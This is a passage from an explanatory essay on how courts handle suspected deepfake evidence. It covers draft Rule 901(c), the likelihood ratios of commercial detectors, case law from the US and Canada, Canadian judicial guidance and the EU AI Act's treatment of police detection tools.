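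Capra thought the draft would have changed the outcome of two recent cases. A New York appeals court excluded a suspected deepfake video because it had not been sufficiently authenticated, and a dissenting judge objected that the ruling would force parties to disprove fakery every time. The draft would require a stronger showing than that court did before an inquiry could begin. A federal court in Virginia let witness testimony authenticate a video despite a credible challenge. The draft would require stronger proof of authenticity after such a challenge.

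Neither the draft nor its note mentions detector scores, so it is an open question whether a bare score would be enough for the first step. Likelihood ratios give a rough idea of the answer. A flagged file is more likely fake than genuine only if the other evidence already puts the chance of a fake above a certain level:

minimum chance before the flag = 1 / (1 + likelihood ratio)

The table applies this to the results that Chandra and colleagues and Lin and colleagues obtained with commercial tools.

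| Tool that flags the file | Likelihood ratio of "fake" | Minimum chance of a fake before the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Best image tool in Chandra and colleagues' test | About 65 | 1.5% |
| Reality Defender on images | 7.6 | 12% |
| Hive on video | 3.6 | 22% |
| AI or Not on video | 1.4 | 42% |

A flag from the best image tool might be enough with only slight support from other evidence. A flag from the detector AI or Not would add almost nothing to a nearly even case. These figures come from particular collections of files, though, and a party with only a score can't give the judge a ratio. A score of 0.94 could be strong evidence from one detector and worthless from another. A score alone should therefore usually fail the first step, while a score backed by a validation study on similar files might pass.

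Judges could be more lenient in practice. Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, suggested that a defendant might clear the first step fairly easily, for instance with a sworn statement that he was not the person in the video. Capra replied that a judge would still have to find such a statement sufficient. A defendant who lies under oath risks prosecution for perjury, while the operator of a detection website risks very little if it returns a wrong score. That is one reason to accept a defendant's own denial when a carefully tested detector's result would not be enough, which would otherwise be strange.

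Shapiro asked how anyone could take the first step if AI fakes were completely undetectable. Capra acknowledged the difficulty but thought that a file's origin on a particular device, or its place among genuine files, might reveal a fake.

He later proposed a longer list of useful facts, which Brinsa (2026) sets out in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*. It contains missing or odd metadata, inconsistent timestamps, unexplained edits or compression artefacts, the absence of the original file, gaps in the record of who held it, glitches in the sound or its synchronisation, the other party's known use of AI tools, and independent evidence that contradicts the item. The list does not include a detector's score, and Brinsa, a business consultant, counts at most two of the eight facts as things a person can see or hear in the recording.

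Localisation could help a challenger get from a score to one of these facts. If a tool marked the attacker's face, a forensic examiner could check whether that region had a different compression history from the rest of the frame. The judge could then consider the examiner's finding, and the detector's reliability would no longer matter much. A heatmap would be less useful without this kind of follow-up.

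Rule 104(a) frees a judge from most of the evidence rules when she decides whether evidence is admissible. She could probably consider a detector's report when deciding whether a video was authentic, even if she would not let the jury hear about it. If she admitted the video, the defendant could still argue to the jury that it was fake, but any expert opinion he offered based on the detector's score would have to satisfy Rule 702.

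A label of "real" would also do little for the party that has to take the second step. In Lin and colleagues' test, Hive was about 73% as likely to label a fake video "real" as it was to label a genuine video "real". If the judge thought a video had a 50% chance of being fake, this label would lower the chance to about 42%, so finding the phone would help the prosecutor more.

### The October meeting in Boston

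The committee deferred both drafts to its autumn meeting so that technical experts and practising lawyers could examine them. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, urged the committee in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to ask whether the rules were needed and whether companies could work with them.

The committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026 and opened with a panel on deepfakes, where OpenAI and Meta gave their warnings. Hany Farid, the computer scientist V.S. Subrahmanian and a NIST staff member were also on the panel. There was no quick agreement on a rule. Five days later, Brinsa still described Rule 901(c) as a working draft that the committee had not approved. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project,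 partly because of its burdens on lawyers and the difficulty of defining AI.

Neither AI rule is among the amendments that the judiciary put out for comment in August. U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026) lists only Rules 104 and 902 from the evidence rules. Furman told the committee in May that even a draft published that summer could not take effect until December 2028. On the same timetable, a draft published next summer could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest. Before then, detectors used in court will have to meet the existing rules.

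The committee's caution has some basis. In the judiciary's survey, only 15 of 931 judges had faced a deepfake challenge. Of the others, 82% said they would want some initial showing before they considered a claim of fabrication, as the draft requires. Only a narrow majority wanted the rules to change. But one judge mentioned a Texas case, which Brinsa looked up. A confidential informant had given the government fabricated audiovisual material convincing enough to get someone indicted. The government later dropped the case. The fabrication became public when the informant was sentenced for obstructing justice, and it remains unclear whether AI was involved.

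### Claims of fakery in Iowa and Ontario

State courts have rejected challenges that rested only on the existence of deepfakes. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes *State v. Amyda*, which the Iowa Supreme Court decided on 9 October. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, clothes and body, and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. The police never found the recording device and could not trace the file's digital history.

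The defendant argued that nobody who had seen the abuse or knew how the recording was made could authenticate it. He also argued that the video was a copy of doubtful authenticity, because modern AI can produce convincing fakes. The court held that distinctive details and surrounding circumstances can authenticate a recording, and that the woman's testimony was enough. His lawyer had pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The court agreed that convincing fabrications were a growing risk, but found that speculation did not raise a genuine question about authenticity.

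The case also shows why the first step of Rule 901(c) matters. Suppose Iowa had the rule and the defendant had produced a "fake" label from an online detector. If the judge had accepted the label as sufficient, the prosecution would have had to show that the video was more likely than not authentic, with no device, no original and a victim who had slept through the events. It might still have succeeded, because a forger would have needed to know what her bedroom and his tattoo looked like. But detectors make more mistakes on copies that have passed through apps, and victims often have only a copy. If courts accept weak scores at the first step, some genuine videos of abuse may never reach a jury.

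In the Ontario case of *R. v. Medow*, the prosecution had much better records. According to CANTECH Law's *That’s not me, that’s a deepfake!* (2026), the defendant faced charges that included impersonating a police officer and assaulting one during a traffic stop. The officer's body camera and car camera recorded the encounter, but the defendant questioned the footage's authenticity. The International Bar Association's *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI* reports that Justice Brock Jones took judicial notice that deepfakes had spread widely, accepting this as fact without requiring proof. But he rejected the unsupported claim that someone had manipulated the footage.

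### Judging a fake by eye in California

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, the court reached the opposite conclusion. The plaintiffs submitted a video in which a witness appeared to testify in their favour. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed, among other things, that the witness spoke in a flat voice, showed little emotion and kept repeating the same expressions. In September 2025 she found that the plaintiffs had submitted AI-generated evidence and ended their case as a sanction. They asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had suspected fakery without proving it, and she refused in November.

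She gave the kind of reasons that supporters of explanation want. The plaintiffs could watch the same video and dispute what she had noticed, which they could not have done with a score. A detector might have added little, because the signs were plain to an attentive viewer.

But the method is unlikely to work for long. In tests by Shykula and colleagues, viewers recognised only about half of recent fakes and called a quarter of real clips fake. A real witness may also speak flatly because she is nervous or reading from notes. Repeated movements are a stronger sign of a fake, since people seldom repeat an expression exactly, but a video call that freezes and restarts could produce something similar. A judge who ends a case on such grounds should want other evidence too, such as the original file or the witness in person.

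### An acquittal in New Hampshire

A prosecutor who has to prove that a defendant used a deepfake must meet a much higher standard than either step of Rule 901(c) sets. In September 2026, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Jaxen Cole, a social media influencer, on two felony counts of fraudulent use of deepfakes (Martin, *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*). Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, calls the case the state's first deepfake prosecution and takes the acquittal as a sign of how hard it is to prove that something is AI-generated.

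That may be right, but the verdict alone is weak evidence for it, because juries do not give reasons when they acquit. New Hampshire's offence requires a deepfake of an identifiable person and a purpose such as embarrassing, harassing or defaming that person. The jurors might have doubted that AI made the material, that Cole was responsible for it, or that he had the necessary purpose. A better detector could have addressed only the first doubt.

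Even there, it might not have helped enough. The prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, a standard courts do not put a number on. Suppose a juror wanted to be at least 95% sure that a video was fake, which means odds of 19 to 1. With Hive's likelihood ratio of 3.6, the other evidence would already have to make the juror about 84% sure. Prosecutors would usually do better to look for the AI account, the prompts or the unaltered original on a suspect's computer, which could also help show who made the fake.

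### The liar's dividend

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that deepfakes give people who want to dismiss genuine recordings. The Ghanaian candidate who disowned a video of his own speech was trying to use this advantage. In court, a defendant can benefit if jurors come to distrust all video, even if the defendant hasn't persuaded anyone that a particular video is fake.

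The note to draft Rule 901(c) points to existing ways of dealing with this. Judges can exclude evidence that would mainly confuse or distract a jury. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court in New York overturned a verdict for the defendant after the defendant's lawyer told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

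A false alarm from a detector makes such an argument more dangerous, because it gives the lawyer something specific to cite. It is also easy to obtain. Suppose a defendant runs a genuine video through several detectors, each of which wrongly flags 5% of genuine files. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags the video is:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% for five detectors

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% for ten detectors

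Real detectors tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figures would probably be lower, but a lawyer could also try different copies of the video. The court might then hear only about the detector that returned "fake".

The missing results can reverse the meaning of the evidence. Suppose that each of the five detectors also catches 80% of fakes. One "fake" label on its own has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, which is fairly strong evidence of a fake. One "fake" and four "real" labels together have a ratio of:

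(0.80 × 0.20⁴) / (0.05 × 0.95⁴) ≈ 0.03

The complete results are about 32 times as likely if the video is genuine as if it is fake. A judge should therefore ask which other tools the party tried, and what they returned, before considering a score. An explanation can't replace this information, because the detector that raised the false alarm could also supply a heatmap.

Explanations can still help someone whose genuine video is challenged as fake. If an explanation accurately shows that the detector flagged a video because of its blurred background, a prosecutor has something specific to rebut. With only a score, she has to challenge the detector in general or pay for a full examination of the file. An explanation of this kind might have cleared up the false alarm about Netanyahu's café video.

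### Canadian guidance for judges

The Canadian Judicial Council addressed detectors more directly than the American committee did. According to Lee's (2026) summary for defendants and their lawyers, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, the council accepted commercial detectors as useful for screening but not as conclusive proof, especially for high-quality video. A court may treat a detector's result only as an aid. A party that relies on a detector should have an expert explain its method and error rates, so a score alone is not enough, even if the detector is accurate.

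The guidance is not binding and creates no new law. It separates three questions that a detector's label tends to merge. Authentication is whether there is evidence that an item is what someone claims it is, reliability is whether a court can reasonably use it for its purpose, and weight is how much it matters beside the other evidence. A forwarded video could be authentic enough to admit and still deserve little weight because nobody knows who had it before. The council also distinguishes between a file and what it shows. Storage records can show that a file hasn't changed since someone saved it, but the file could have been fake from the start.

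Judges should also notice how witnesses describe a recording. A witness who testifies that someone sent her a video and that she has no reason to doubt it has not vouched for what it shows. A lawyer could raise the same problem with testimony about a detector. An officer who says that the software returned "real" can confirm what was on the screen, but may not know how often that result is wrong.

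When a party openly relies on AI, the council suggests asking whether specialists accept the tool, whether someone can explain and test its method, whether its error rates are known, whether a person supervised it, and whether the witness can explain how it affected the result. These questions cover both explanation and measured accuracy. Few current detectors would do well on all five, which is one reason for Grossman's attempt to build a tool for Canadian courts.

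The council is as wary of the liar's dividend as the American drafters are. A claim of AI fakery needs its own support, such as unexplained edits, a missing original or someone with a motive to fabricate the evidence. But judges should not dismiss such a claim outright. In *R. v. Cheng*, another Ontario case that the guidance cites, the court agreed that the possibility of manipulated electronic records called for care in weighing the exhibits. The council also encourages parties to preserve files in their original format and disclose them early if they can expect a dispute. That may help a defendant more than any detector, because the defence's expert could examine the file before its history is lost.

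The council cites *Mendones* as an example of a court using its ordinary powers against fabricated evidence, but it warns judges not to rely on their own eyes, since the flaws that reveal today's fakes may soon disappear. It also warns against the opposite mistake of thinking technology is more precise than it is. A score of 0.94 is more likely to encourage that mistake than an expert's statement that the evidence moderately supports forgery.

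### Police tools under the EU AI Act

The EU regulates some of these tools before their results reach a court. The high-risk uses of AI listed in its AI Act include evaluating the reliability of evidence for the police when they investigate or prosecute crimes. A detector that helps detectives decide whether a video is real seems to fit that description.

The history of the Act makes this less certain. In 2021 the European Commission proposed a separate entry for police tools that detect deepfakes. The member states' governments removed it during negotiations, and it is not in the final Act. A vendor could argue that lawmakers meant to leave detectors out. The stronger reading is that they kept the entry on evidence to cover detectors that assess evidence in a case, but did not want to treat every police use of a detector as high-risk. The Act also exempts some listed tools that perform only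 narrow or preparatory tasks. This exemption might cover a detector that only helps officers decide which seized files to open first.

The maker of a high-risk detector must state its accuracy, keep automatic logs, and design it so that users can interpret and overrule its output. The instructions must describe any features that help explain an output, but the Act does not require every tool to give reasons for each verdict. People whom a decision significantly affects can also ask for an explanation of its main elements and the AI system's role in it, subject to exceptions in EU or national law. A suspect might learn that a detector's result contributed to a decision against him, but not what in the video triggered that result.

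These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as evaluating evidence, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Even then, each country's law of evidence, not the Act, will determine whether a criminal court may hear a detector's verdict.
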